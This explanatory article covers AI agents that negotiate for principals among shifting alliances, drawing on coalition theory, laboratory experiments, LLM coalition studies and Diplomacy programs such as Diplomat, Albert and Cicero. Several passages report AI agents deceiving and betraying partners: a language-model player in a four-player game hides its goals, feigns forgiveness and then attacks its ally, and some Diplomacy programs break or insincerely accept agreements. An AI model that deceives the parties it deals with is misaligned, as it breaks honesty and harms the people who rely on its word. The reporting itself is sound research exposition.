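# AI agents acting for a principal among shifting alliances

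## Acting for someone among changing friends and rivals

A delegated agent is an AI system that negotiates, makes promises or acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, without asking for approval of each step. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, defines a principal as whoever the agent acts for and answers to, which can be a single user, a team or a whole company. Lawyers, estate agents and ambassadors have long acted for principals in this way. Language-model agents are a newer kind, in which a large language model makes the decisions and writes the messages.

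AI agents already make real deals for people. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. The company's model, Claude, briefly interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy and at what price, and the agents then negotiated with each other and closed deals without human approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, after which the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. Businesses use agents for larger sums. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents negotiate supplier contracts while companies are still working out how much authority to give software. That authority matters because the agent's offers and acceptances directly set the terms the firm gets, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes for supply chains.

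The mandate is what the principal has authorised the agent to seek, offer and promise. Li and Shi (2026) give the example of a used-car sale in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* The seller tells her agent to ask for $15,000, accept no less than $12,000, and reveal neither that minimum nor her eagerness to sell. The buyer never sees these instructions. The seller stays in touch with her agent during the talks and can change her mind.

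A mandate usually covers more than a price. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists purpose, scope, authority, duration and whether the agent may delegate to another agent, which can never have more authority than the agent delegating to it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for individuals, requires them to reach an agreement within the mandate when one is possible and to make no deal when none is, so an agent that closes every deal fails. How often an agent should stop and ask is unsettled. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic is considering this question, along with how suspicious an agent should be of the agents it meets. The company has also explored a document, signed by the user, that would serve as a written mandate by setting out the task and the rules.

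### Why a third party changes the task

The car sale is a small mixed-motive setting, in which the parties gain from cooperating but also compete. If the buyer would pay up to $14,000, both sides prefer a sale at any price between $12,000 and $14,000 to no sale, but within that range the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "mixed-motive" from the economist Thomas Schelling.

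A coalition, or alliance, is a group of parties that coordinate their actions for a shared gain, such as three shops that hire one delivery van together. Commitments are mostly what hold it together. A commitment is an obligation that one party owes another, with a stated action, condition and deadline, such as "we will order 500 units through the joint contract by 1 March, if you order as many." Much of what negotiators tell each other is looser, including cheap talk, which is messages that bind nobody and require the sender to give up nothing, such as "we are leaning towards working with you."

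O'Neill and colleagues, drawing on the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, point out that cheap talk can change what even perfectly rational parties do. If two firms both gain from ordering on the same day and one announces Tuesday, the other can believe it because the speaker has no reason to lie. When the speaker does have a reason to lie, the listener has less reason to believe the announcement. A commitment with no contract, deposit or reputation behind it is then only cheap talk about the future.

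Two parties can agree or fail to agree, but with three, any two can agree at the expense of the third. These alliances can change from one week to the next. The number of possible coalitions grows quickly with the number of parties. Three parties can form four coalitions of two or more members, and seven can form 120.

Promises also interfere with each other. If one shop promises another to share the van with nobody else, it harms the third shop without ever speaking to it. An outsider who dislikes a coalition may be able to break it up by paying one member to leave. *MPAC* notes that when the agents of independent principals disagree, no person or program above them has the authority to decide.

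O'Neill and colleagues built a game to study agents in this position. Four players fight over a map, each with a secret objective, and they can talk privately and make non-binding deals. In one game, Yellow's relationship with Blue could never be understood without considering Green. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives clashed, allied itself with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later turned on Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its help for several more turns, and then won on turn 17 by attacking it.

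In the same experiments, language-model agents won more often when they were free to change partners. They won 22.2% of their games when they could negotiate with anyone, 16.7% when the researchers told them to deal with a single opponent, and 12.3% when they could not negotiate at all. The agents were playing a conquest game in which the first player to reach its objective wins, so the size of the gap should not be assumed to hold in purchasing or diplomacy.

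### The game of Diplomacy

Much of the research on this problem uses Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959. Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, provinces that each allow their owner to keep one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 centres wins. The players can also agree to stop and split a draw among all survivors.

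Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) describes a game without dice in which each turn begins with negotiation, lasting 15 minutes in most turns. Players may talk privately in twos and threes, and they may say anything. Agreements, including written ones, "do not bind a player". Everyone then secretly writes an order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time.

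Players need each other because of the support rule. All units are equally strong and only one can stand in a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A neighbouring unit can give up its own move to lend its strength to another unit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes a case where France and Germany both order a unit into Burgundy. With one unit each, neither gets in. If the French army in Marseille supports the French army moving from Paris, France has two against one and takes the province, unless Italy attacks Marseille the same turn, which cancels the support.

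A unit can support another player's unit in the same way. If the army in Marseille had been Italian, France's attack would have depended on an Italian order that France could not see until its own orders were final.

In an example from the rulebook, the Russian player tells Germany that his army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. The German army ordered into Prussia cannot move, and neither can the fleet that was to take its place. This is deception, which means sending a message meant to make another party believe what the sender thinks is false. It is also betrayal, which means breaking a promise to a party that was relying on it. A player can betray without deceiving if they make a sincere promise but later change their mind and break it.

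Which side a party supports tends to change with the score. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in *No Press Diplomacy* that when one power takes the lead in the board game Diplomacy, the others commonly join forces to hold it back and force a draw. About 60% of the 156,468 human games they collected ended in draws.

Research on Diplomacy describes three versions of the game. In the Press version, which researchers often call full-press, players talk privately. In Public Press, everyone sees every message. In No Press, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls by its hobby name, Gunboat, players send no messages but still use their orders as signals. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a stranger's unit, and massing units on a border amounts to a declaration of war. Where the software accepts impossible orders, players use those as signals too. For example, a Russian order to support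 an English attack that could never happen may be a hint to France about whom to attack.

Diplomacy attracted AI researchers because it involves cooperation, whereas their earlier successes came in purely competitive games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where talking is worthless. In finite games of that sort, a program can in principle play against itself until nobody can beat it on average. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains that this guarantee disappears once cooperation matters. A program that has only played itself may settle on habits that no human ally would understand or trust. The paper introduced Cicero, the first program to reach human level in full-press Diplomacy, the version in which players talk to each other. The game is also convenient for measurement because every turn leaves a written set of orders to compare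 with what the players promised. With *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), researchers can run ordinary language models through the full-press game without training them for it first.

Diplomacy is in some respects a poor model of most delegated work. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, object that the standard game is zero-sum. One player's gain is always a loss for others, so all seven can never do better together. Two players can help each other for a while, but the other five lose by it, and a skilled player is likely to put much effort into deceiving and undermining the rest. The paper's variant has no single winner. Players earn points each year for holding more supply centres than units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years, so everyone can do well by disarming.

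Companies that buy together are closer to the variant than to the original game. To win the original, according to its rulebook, "a player must eventually stand alone", which a purchasing department never has to do. Diplomacy players accept betrayal as part of the game, whereas a firm that breaks its word may be sued or find no partners the next year. Diplomacy players also have no principal with private limits and changeable wishes, so an agent can learn a good deal from the game about predicting other parties but almost nothing about staying loyal to its principal.

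### Three buyers and a supplier

In a simpler case, closer to ordinary business, firms A, B and C all buy the same part from one supplier that discounts large orders. A firm that orders alone saves nothing. Any two that pool their orders save 60 between them (in thousands of dollars, say), and all three together save 90. Each firm has an agent acting for it, and this example focuses on A's.

All three firms gain from the pool, but they compete over how to divide the 90. If A and B go ahead without C, C gets nothing, so promising B exclusivity harms C. An even split of 30 each is the only division that gives no pair a reason to break away.

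Suppose that every unit the buyers save is a unit the supplier loses, and that the three buyers have settled on saving 30 each. The supplier privately offers B a discount of 31 to order alone. If only B accepts, A and C can still pool their orders and save 60, so the supplier's total loss rises from 90 to 91. The supplier gains only if a second buyer also leaves, so it makes the same offer to A. If A accepts, C is left alone and saves nothing, and the supplier loses 62 instead of 90.

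If B leaves but C stays, A loses nothing, since half of 60 is still 30. The danger is that A then depends entirely on C, just when the supplier has the most to gain from approaching C. The supplier may also approach A's agent first. The agent would then have an offer that is better for A than the pool, while C is counting on A to stay.

### What the agent has to track

A's agent needs to keep track of what each party wants, how reliable each party is, which commitments are still open, and what A now wants.

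The agent first considers the other parties' interests, to see who has a reason to change sides. It has to estimate what B, C and the supplier would each gain from every outcome it can foresee. It infers this mostly from their behaviour, since none of them is obliged to tell it. These estimates go out of date. If B's warehouse fills up, B needs fewer parts, and the pool that suited it on Monday is worth little to it by Friday.

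A party's reliability is separate from whose side it is on, and an agent that kept one friend-or-foe score for each party would confuse the two. C may want the pool badly and still miss the order date because its finance department is slow. The supplier is working against the pool but may honour every quotation it gives. To judge reliability, the agent needs a record of what each party agreed to do and whether it did it.

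An agent should keep a separate list of open commitments, both those it has made and those it has received, with the action, condition and deadline of each. Informal memory tends to fail on the conditions. Suppose firm A has told firm B that it will sign once firm C signs, C has told A that it will sign once B does, and B is waiting for A. All three want the deal and are behaving honestly, but nobody signs. An agent that remembers only that "everyone is on board" will not find the problem. B and C may also have made promises to each other that A's agent has never seen.

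Anthropic's markets suggest that an agent can have instructions and still know too little about what its principal wants. The interviews for Project Deal took less than ten minutes, and participants could not step in afterwards. One of them ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In *Project Swap* (2026), a later and more controlled Anthropic experiment, agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat about their tastes. When an agent ranked ten books for its person, it put a pair in the right order 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considered that good for so short a conversation, but the market still fell short, mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented and much less because of how they traded.

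A principal's wishes can also change during the talks. If A's managers cancel the product that uses the part, a pool worth 90 becomes worthless to A. By then the agent may have made promises to B and C, who have turned down the supplier's offers because of them.

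## Why alliances form and fall apart

Coalition theory starts with the value of each possible coalition, which is the total its members could gain by working together, however they later divide it. For the three buyers, the value is 0 for a firm alone, 60 for any pair and 90 for all three.

The core is the set of ways to divide a joint gain that no group of members could improve on by breaking away. Suppose the firms agree that A gets 40, B gets 30 and C gets 20. This division is outside the core because B and C get 50 together but could save 60 as a pair, so they could drop A and each get 5 more.

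Only the even split of 30 each is inside it, and a short calculation shows why. Call the three shares a, b and c. No pair has a reason to leave if

a + b ≥ 60, a + c ≥ 60 and b + c ≥ 60.

Each share appears twice in these conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 180, and the shares must total at least 90. The firms have exactly 90 to divide, so every pair must get exactly 60, which leaves 30 for the third firm.

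All three firms together save 90 and any two save 60, so each firm adds 30 to what the other two save. If a firm takes more than it adds, the others have a reason to drop it. If a pair could save only 50, each firm would add 40, and the agents could bargain over many safe divisions, including the 40, 30 and 20 that failed before.

### When no division is safe

Now suppose the supplier improves its discount for pairs, so that any two firms ordering together save 72, while all three together still save 90. The supplier has a motive to do this, because if two firms order together and the third pays full price, it gives up 72 instead of 90.

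Every pair must now get at least 72 to stay in the pool. Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 216, so the total must be at least 108. Only 90 is available, so the core is empty. However the firms divide the 90, some pair gains by leaving.

The firms could go round in circles:

- A and B leave the even split and take 36 each, and C gets nothing.
- C offers B 40 to form a new pair and keeps 32. A gets nothing.
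- A offers C 37 and keeps 35. B gets nothing.
- B offers A 36 and keeps 36, and the firms are back at the first step.

At every step, both firms in the new pair do better than they did before. Each agent is serving its principal, and the alliances can keep changing even if nobody lies.

The supplier's private offer of 31 to B has the same effect for less money. B then needs at least 31 to stay, while A and C still need 60 between them. The total is 91, but the pool saves only 90.

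When B is wavering, A's agent can calculate whether the core is empty, which may be hard to tell from the negotiation alone. If the core is not empty, a different split can keep everyone in. If it is empty, a larger share for B only gives some other pair a reason to leave, so the agent has to change something besides the split. With pairs saving 72, a contract that charges each departing firm 6 would hold the alliance together, because a pair that left would keep only 60 after paying. The prospect of buying together again next year can also discourage firms from leaving.

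Parties can still sign a deal when the core is empty, but something other than its terms has to keep them in it.

### Partners who can turn on each other

The core calculation treats the agreed division as final. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on binding agreements that grow over time, makes this assumption explicit. In its model, a coalition that has signed an agreement acts as a single player, and its members never renegotiate the division. Allowing them to do so would probably change the paper's results on whether a coalition of everyone eventually forms.

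*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies politics where no institution can enforce a promise. Each player has some amount of power. A group with more than half of the total can take control and expel everyone else, and then the same rule applies among the winners. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it could expel the rest and then stay together. A smaller group that would immediately split is no threat, because the members who would be expelled next have no reason to join it.

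In a game with four players of power 3, 4, 5 and 10, a group needs more than 11 of the total 22 to win. The player with 10 cannot win alone but can win with any one of the others, so it looks like the obvious ally for each of them.

Joining player 10 is a mistake for players 3, 4 and 5. In a pair, 10 has the majority and can expel its partner. In a coalition of three, 10 still has the majority, because even 4 and 5 together have only 9. If all four players form a coalition, 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and can expel 10.

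The three weaker players, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, can stay together because none of them has more than half of their total power of 12. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of those two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker has no reason to help expel the third. The lasting coalition is therefore these three, without the most powerful player.

A small change in the numbers shows that strength alone is not the problem. Give the third player 8 instead of 5. Now 3, 4 and 8 cannot last, because 8 outweighs the other two. But 3, 8 and 10 can. Neither of the strong players has a majority of the 21, and whichever pair expelled the third member, its stronger half could then expel the weaker. The weakest player is safe because two strong ones hold each other in check. (A coalition of 4, 8 and 10 would also last, but if members share the gains in proportion to their power, 8 and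 10 get more with the weaker partner.)

Before it joins a strong partner, an agent should work out what that partner could do inside the group once the outsiders are gone. Suppose a manufacturer that buys ten times as many parts as A proposes a joint order under its own contract with the supplier. If A gives up its other options before they agree how to split the discount, the manufacturer may be able to decide the split alone. A's agent needs a binding contract that sets the split, a veto over changes, or another member big enough to resist the manufacturer.

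### How people treat strong partners

People avoid partners who are too strong, at least in the laboratory. Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, had 240 participants in Wuhan play a voting game to divide a prize. Each group had three weak players with 4 votes each and a strong player with either 7 or 9. In both versions, the strong player needed only one weak partner for a majority, and the weak players could form a majority without the strong player only if all three agreed.

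Before a coalition forms, 7 and 9 votes are worth the same. The researchers measured this with the Shapley value, which here is the share of possible joining orders in which a player turns a losing group into a winning one. In both versions, it is one half for the strong player and one sixth for each weak player.

The difference appeared when the partners chose the split only after forming the coalition. The split then needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 of a pair's 11 votes had just under two thirds, so the weak partner could block any split. With 9 of 13 votes, the strong player had just over two thirds and could take everything.

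In the 9-vote version, when players agreed on a coalition and how to split the prize at the same time, 94.5% of coalitions paired the strong player with a weak one. When they agreed on the split later, this fell to 37%, and about half of the coalitions consisted of the three weak players. The strong player's average share of the prize fell from 64% to 32%. Delaying the split did not cause a similar drop in the 7-vote version, where the strong player averaged 47%.

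The weak players had good reason to treat the two versions differently. When the prize was split later, a weak player who joined a 7-vote partner kept a veto and got 49% on average. That was the best choice available, since an even split among the three weak players gave each of them 33%. A weak player who joined a 9-vote partner had no veto and got only 26% on average, which made joining a poor choice.

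An agent that represents the strong party has the opposite problem of making its principal safe to join. Ke and colleagues let players send messages about the split they intended, but this did not help the 9-vote players. They asked for 49% of the prize on average in their messages, then proposed 70% for themselves once the coalition existed. Without a binding offer, potential partners cannot tell a strong player that intends to share fairly from one that does not.

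People are worse at seeing the danger when the first offer is generous. *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) tested the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues on 132 students in Hawaii. Three players with power 20, 35 and 45 competed for $5, which the members of the final coalition shared in proportion to their power. Only the coalition of all three is self-enforcing, because in any pair the stronger player can expel the weaker and keep the whole $5.

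The trap tempts the weakest player because it gets $1.00 in the coalition of three but would get $1.82 in a pair with the player who has 35, if the pair lasted. About half of the weakest players accepted a pair when offered one. In the first few games, a single player ended up with the entire pot more than half of the time. The students learned slowly, and the predicted coalition of three formed in about 30% of the early paid games and 40% of the later ones.

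### Caring only about who is in the group

In many alliances, the members cannot bargain freely over shares. A pool might have a fixed rule of equal shares, or the benefit might be something nobody can transfer, such as pleasant colleagues. Game theorists model these cases as hedonic games, in which each party cares only about who is in its own group. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a consulting firm that wants to put its staff into teams that nobody would prefer to leave.

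An arrangement is Nash stable if no single party would rather be alone or move to another existing group, whether or not that group would accept it. Individual stability is easier to satisfy because it only rules out moves that leave no member of the receiving group worse off. Business contracts normally need consent, so individual stability is usually the better guide for a delegated agent. Under both definitions, a party can leave without its current partners' consent.

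Whether an alliance among the three buyers counts as stable depends on the test. Suppose that any pair saves 72, all three together save 90, and every group must split its savings equally. The pool of three is Nash stable because a firm that leaves alone goes from 30 to nothing. But it is outside the core because two firms that leave together get 36 each. If A and B leave together, the result is not Nash stable because C would gain by joining them. It is still individually stable because A and B would each lose 6 by letting C in.

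The equal-split rule also stops the cycle of offers. C cannot lure B away from A by offering 40, because any pair must split its 72 evenly. Fixing the sharing rule in advance therefore protects a pool's members from being outbid, though here the surviving pool may have only two members.

Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable arrangement. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a capable party that gets 0.85 by working alone and a less capable one that gets 0.25. Together they get about 0.32 each. The weaker party wants to join the stronger one, but the stronger one prefers to work alone, so neither arrangement is Nash-stable. If the stronger party can refuse, both end up working alone, which is individually stable.

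This kind of chase cannot happen when any two parties value each other equally and each party's satisfaction is the sum of what it gets from its partners. Suppose one party moves and gains 5. Its old and new partners together also gain 5, because every value is mutual. Each such move therefore raises total satisfaction, and because there are finitely many arrangements, the moves must eventually stop. Cohen notes that a Nash-stable arrangement always exists in this case, although finding one can be computationally hard.

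### Looking ahead to the replies

The core depends only on whether a group gains from its next move. In the cycle above, A and B left an even split of 30 each for 36 each, but C then lured B away, leaving A with nothing. If A's agent had expected that, it might have kept the even split.

*Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (Chwe, 1994) models this kind of foresight among groups that form freely and act in public but cannot sign binding contracts. Before a group moves, it considers that another group may react, that a third may react to that, and so on without limit.

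Chwe's solution is the largest consistent set. An outcome belongs to it if every possible departure could be followed by replies that lead to another outcome in the set that leaves at least one member of the departing group no better off than before. That risk is enough to keep the member from leaving. The definition is circular because it uses the set to decide what belongs in it. Chwe takes the largest set that satisfies the definition.

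This kind of stability can exist even when the core is empty. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves that the largest consistent set is never empty in games where a coalition can divide its gain freely among its members. When each pair saves 72, the three buyers have an empty core, but a pool could still hold together if its members fear what would happen after they left.

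It is less clear how much an agent should rely on such fear. A is safer staying if C would respond to its departure by seeking an alliance with B. But C might seek one with A instead and offer it 40, in which case A would gain twice by leaving. Chwe's definition counts any possible bad reply as a deterrent, however unlikely.

Dutta and Vohra (2015), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, criticise a related approach, the farsighted stable set, on similar grounds. It considers chains of moves in which each group that moves must end up better off but need not choose its best available move. An agent could therefore reject a good deal to avoid replies that no sensible opponent would make. To use foresight well, the agent must forecast what the others will actually do.

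### Language models choosing their partners

Guo and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can settle into stable groups. They used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and scored each one on mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents sorted themselves into groups to answer a question. They could then stay or switch groups, with at most one switch per round. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds, and the researchers counted a timeout as unstable.

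The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. With a plain prompt that only asked for a preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable arrangement. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a structured prompt raised it to 73.2%. With the structured prompt, each agent had to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, consider the cost of coordinating, and then choose by expected value per member. Random grouping produced a stable arrangement in 28.3% of episodes.

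Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten under the structured prompt. All of the models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these percentages are weak evidence of what an agent would do now.

The meaning of "stable" in these results is a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues define a group's value by taking the highest score of any member on each of the three skills, averaging these scores, and subtracting a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members split the result equally.

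In the paper's example of three agents, one pair is worth about 0.10 per member and the group of three about 0.02. The paper presents this as a tradeoff between wider skills and harder coordination. It does not give the values for working alone, but by the same formula they are 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34, about three times the value per member of the pair. The only Nash-stable arrangement is for all three agents to work alone.

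The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. Based on their published skill scores, each is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger groups. Yet under the structured prompt the groups averaged 2.1 members. A simple program that always moved agents to the group with the highest value per member should have left every agent alone and then made no more moves. Guo and colleagues report that their version of this program was stable only 52.1% of the time, which does not fit the formula either.

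The scores were high because of how the researchers checked stability. They asked the models whether any of them would switch groups, repeating each question three times and taking the majority answer. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the models chose to stay in their groups, and a model that kept choosing a bad group would have counted as stable. The groups may still have been useful in some way that the formula misses, since the structured prompt also led to more accurate answers to the questions, scoring 0.81 against 0.72 for the plain prompt.

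Guo and colleagues argue that consistent choices matter more for stability than good ones. When they repeated the same comparison, agents gave the same answer 64% of the time with the plain prompt and 86% with the structured one. Agents that keep changing their minds plausibly cannot settle, but the quality and consistency of choices improved almost exactly together across the five methods compared, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

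The study covers only part of the problem delegated agents face, because its agents had no principals, exchanged no offers and had no reason to hide their preferences. The results suggest that a prompt can help a model compare groups more consistently, but they do not show that the model will choose the right group.

### Unknown values, talk and errors

Every calculation so far has used values that an agent would seldom know, and the three-buyer pool is especially sensitive to errors in them. If A's agent believes that a pair saves 60 when the true figure is 61, it will think the even split is safe. In fact, any two firms have a reason to leave, and the three would need to save 91.5 between them to remove it.

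*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) simulated a program that builds a team by repeatedly adding the agent that contributes most, as long as the contribution is worth the agent's cost. In the main simulation, the program achieved 99.5% of the best possible result. This fell to as low as 66% in tests where the value estimates were noisy or where adding agents did not bring the diminishing returns that the method assumes. The data were invented, so the tests show how the method can fail but not how often it would in practice.

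Past dealings can supply some of the missing values, but only if they cover the relevant alternatives. Cohen studies how to find a stable arrangement from a fixed record of earlier groups. If the record shows what each party got from each partner, it needs to include the kinds of groups that would form if one party moved. If it shows only each party's total benefit, the known guarantee requires much more informative data. Suppose A's agent has records only from years when all three firms pooled their orders. It then has no data on how B and C would do as a pair, which it needs to judge whether they might leave.

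Most of these models also leave out talk. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated Belgian coalition talks with language models in *Digital Pantheon*. They point out that game theory captures the structure of coalitions but omits negotiation in ordinary language. A standard model treats a non-binding message about a future split as cheap talk that should change nothing.

Messages between players do sometimes change the outcome. In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, they did not help the strong player with 9 votes, but they did affect weak players dealing with a strong player who had 7. These weak players had a veto, yet their share of the prize in such pairs fell from 49% without messages to 38% with them, apparently because they competed for the strong player's favour by promising to accept less. Many later asked for more than they had promised to accept, but on average still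 for less than half. An agent can lose its principal's advantage in the same way, by offering concessions before any agreement is signed.

The theory of self-enforcing coalitions assumes that everyone sees the consequences of each move, and an agent that assumes the same of real opponents can choose badly. In the experiment by Jandoc and Juarez, the best move under the theory for the player with power 35 was to propose a coalition of all three players. That would have earned an average of $1.80, while proposing a pair to the weakest player earned $2.84, because so many of the weakest players accepted and could then be expelled. The weakest player did earn the most by following the theory and proposing the coalition of three.

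Small errors also add up across a group. Suppose five close decisions must all go the expected way for an alliance to hold, and each does so 86% of the time, independently of the others. All five will go as expected only 47% of the time. If each goes as expected 64% of the time, all five will do so only 11% of the time. A's agent may therefore understand the interests of B, C and the supplier perfectly and still predict an alliance that does not form.

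## How Diplomacy-playing programs predict allies and enemies

Since the 1980s, researchers have built Diplomacy programs that try to forecast what the other players will do. One of the earliest was Diplomat, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Kraus and Lehmann's *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (1988) describes a program that made and answered proposals and assessed the other players' relations with each other. Their *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) explains its structure, which had five modules named after parts of a government, including a Foreign Office and an Intelligence service.

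Diplomat's partners wrote to it in a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers, because it could not read ordinary English. A suggestion could be as general as England and France agreeing to cooperate against Germany, or as detailed as moving one army from Warsaw to Galicia. The program estimated what each side would gain from a suggestion and entered accepted ones in a table of agreements. It treated an agreed detail as valid until the other party contradicted it in words or actions, because the researchers had found that human negotiators do the same. It also estimated each player's loyalty from their behaviour.

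*Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) reports that the program Diplomat correctly predicted whether an ally intended to keep an agreement in 92% of 63 cases. The paper does not report how many of the agreements the allies kept. If they kept about nine in ten, a program that trusted everybody would have been about as accurate. Diplomat also broke agreements, which the researchers thought made it harder to tell from a human player.

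In 2002 a group of programmers started the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) so that programs could play against each other. Its message language, described in *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010), has levels of difficulty. Players send no messages at level 0, discuss peace and alliances at level 10, and propose specific orders at level 20. Higher levels add packages of several arrangements and the division of supply centres.

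J. van Hal's Albert, a DAIDE program, had a definite test for most kinds of broken promise. According to *Coding Press* (2013), the programming notes for Albert, a peace agreement ended when the other power moved into a province that held one of Albert's units or supply centres. The move also cancelled every other agreement with that power. A promise about orders lasted one turn, and a player broke it by giving different orders. An ally could do nothing all game without breaching an alliance against a named enemy.

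When two agreements conflicted, Albert replaced the old one if the new one lasted at least as long, and otherwise only suspended it. Suppose England and France agreed to keep the English Channel empty and later agreed that an English fleet could enter it for one turn. After that turn, the original ban applied again. Albert was honest with allies and neutral players, but it sometimes, partly at random, accepted an enemy's proposal that it did not plan to keep.

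Both programs kept an explicit record of promises, but they relied on handwritten rules and could negotiate only with players who used the formal language. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, could talk to anyone in English and was far better at predicting other players, but it kept no explicit record of agreements.

### How Cicero predicted the other players

Cicero combined a planner, which chose the moves, with a language model that wrote the messages. It learned from 125,261 games people played on the website webDiplomacy. About a third of these games included messages, almost 13 million in all.

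Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the system with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero has just offered to end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Its best move now depends on England's reply and on whether that reply is sincere.

Cicero started with a model that imitated human play. The model estimated how likely a player was to choose each set of orders, given the board, the recent orders and the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues call its output the anchor policy. If England wrote that it would leave the Channel, the model gave a retreat a higher probability, because people who wrote such messages had often retreated afterward.

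A model trained only to imitate human players is easy to manipulate. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position where such a model assigned a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now assigned an 85% probability to Belgium. In human games, players seldom thank each other for agreements that do not exist, so the model had learned to treat thanks as evidence of an agreement.

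The planner corrected for this by considering what each player stood to gain. It assumed that each player i was trying to maximise

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here π_i is the player's policy, the probability it gives to each set of orders it could submit, and π_−i is the other players' policies. The first term, u_i, is the player's expected score. The second penalizes departures from human-like play. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the policy is from the anchor policy τ_i and is zero when the two are identical, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A player with a large λ behaves as people usually do in that position and conversation, while one with a small λ plays to maximize its expected score.

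If the other players' behaviour is held fixed, the best policy under this formula gives each set of orders a a probability proportional to

τ_i(a) · exp(Q_i(a) / λ),

where Q_i(a) is the expected score from those orders. Suppose that, going by human games, England would keep its word and retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. Suppose also that attacking would raise England's expected share of the final points by 5 percentage points, or 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of a retreat falls only to 71%. With λ at 0.01, it falls to 3%.

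Because the kind of player it faced was unknown, Cicero sampled from six values of λ, ranging from 0.001 to 0.3. A promise from England affected the forecast by changing the anchor policy, without Cicero labeling the message as true or false, and it had less effect when England had a lot to gain by breaking it.

The expected scores came from a separate model that learned by playing against itself. A similar penalty kept it close to human play during training. The practice games had no conversations because simulating the messages would have taken too much computing time.

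### Conversations that others cannot see

Diplomacy players negotiate in private, so they know different things. If Cicero and Italy plan an attack on Austria, Cicero should not assume that Austria knows about it when predicting Austria's orders. Cicero therefore predicted each opponent's orders separately, using only its conversation with that opponent.

Cicero could not see the other players' conversations with each other. If Germany had promised to support a French attack, for example, the German and French orders would fit together. To allow for such agreements, Cicero drew 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders from its separate forecasts and gave more weight to those that fitted together the way human players' orders tend to.

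Expecting secret coordination helps only if it is happening. Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's scoring model with an earlier one that assumed everyone acted independently. Against six opponents who coordinated, Cicero's model scored 55 and the earlier one scored 47. Among programs that did not coordinate, Cicero's model did worse, scoring 22 to the earlier model's 26.

### From plan to message

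After forecasting the other players' moves, Cicero chose the orders with the highest expected score, with a small bonus for orders that fitted its conversations. In the French example, if England agreed to stop fighting, Cicero predicted a retreat 85% of the time, pulled back its own fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. If England said it could not trust France, Cicero predicted an attack about 90% of the time and attacked Edinburgh with its fleet. If England said it would leave only if France also moved its units out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because moving them would have made it too vulnerable.

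Cicero's planner passed its decision to the language model as an "intent", which listed the orders Cicero meant to give and the orders it wanted its partner to give. To choose the partner's orders, Cicero first discarded any that the partner was unlikely to play or that a person would be unlikely to propose. From the rest, it picked those best for itself.

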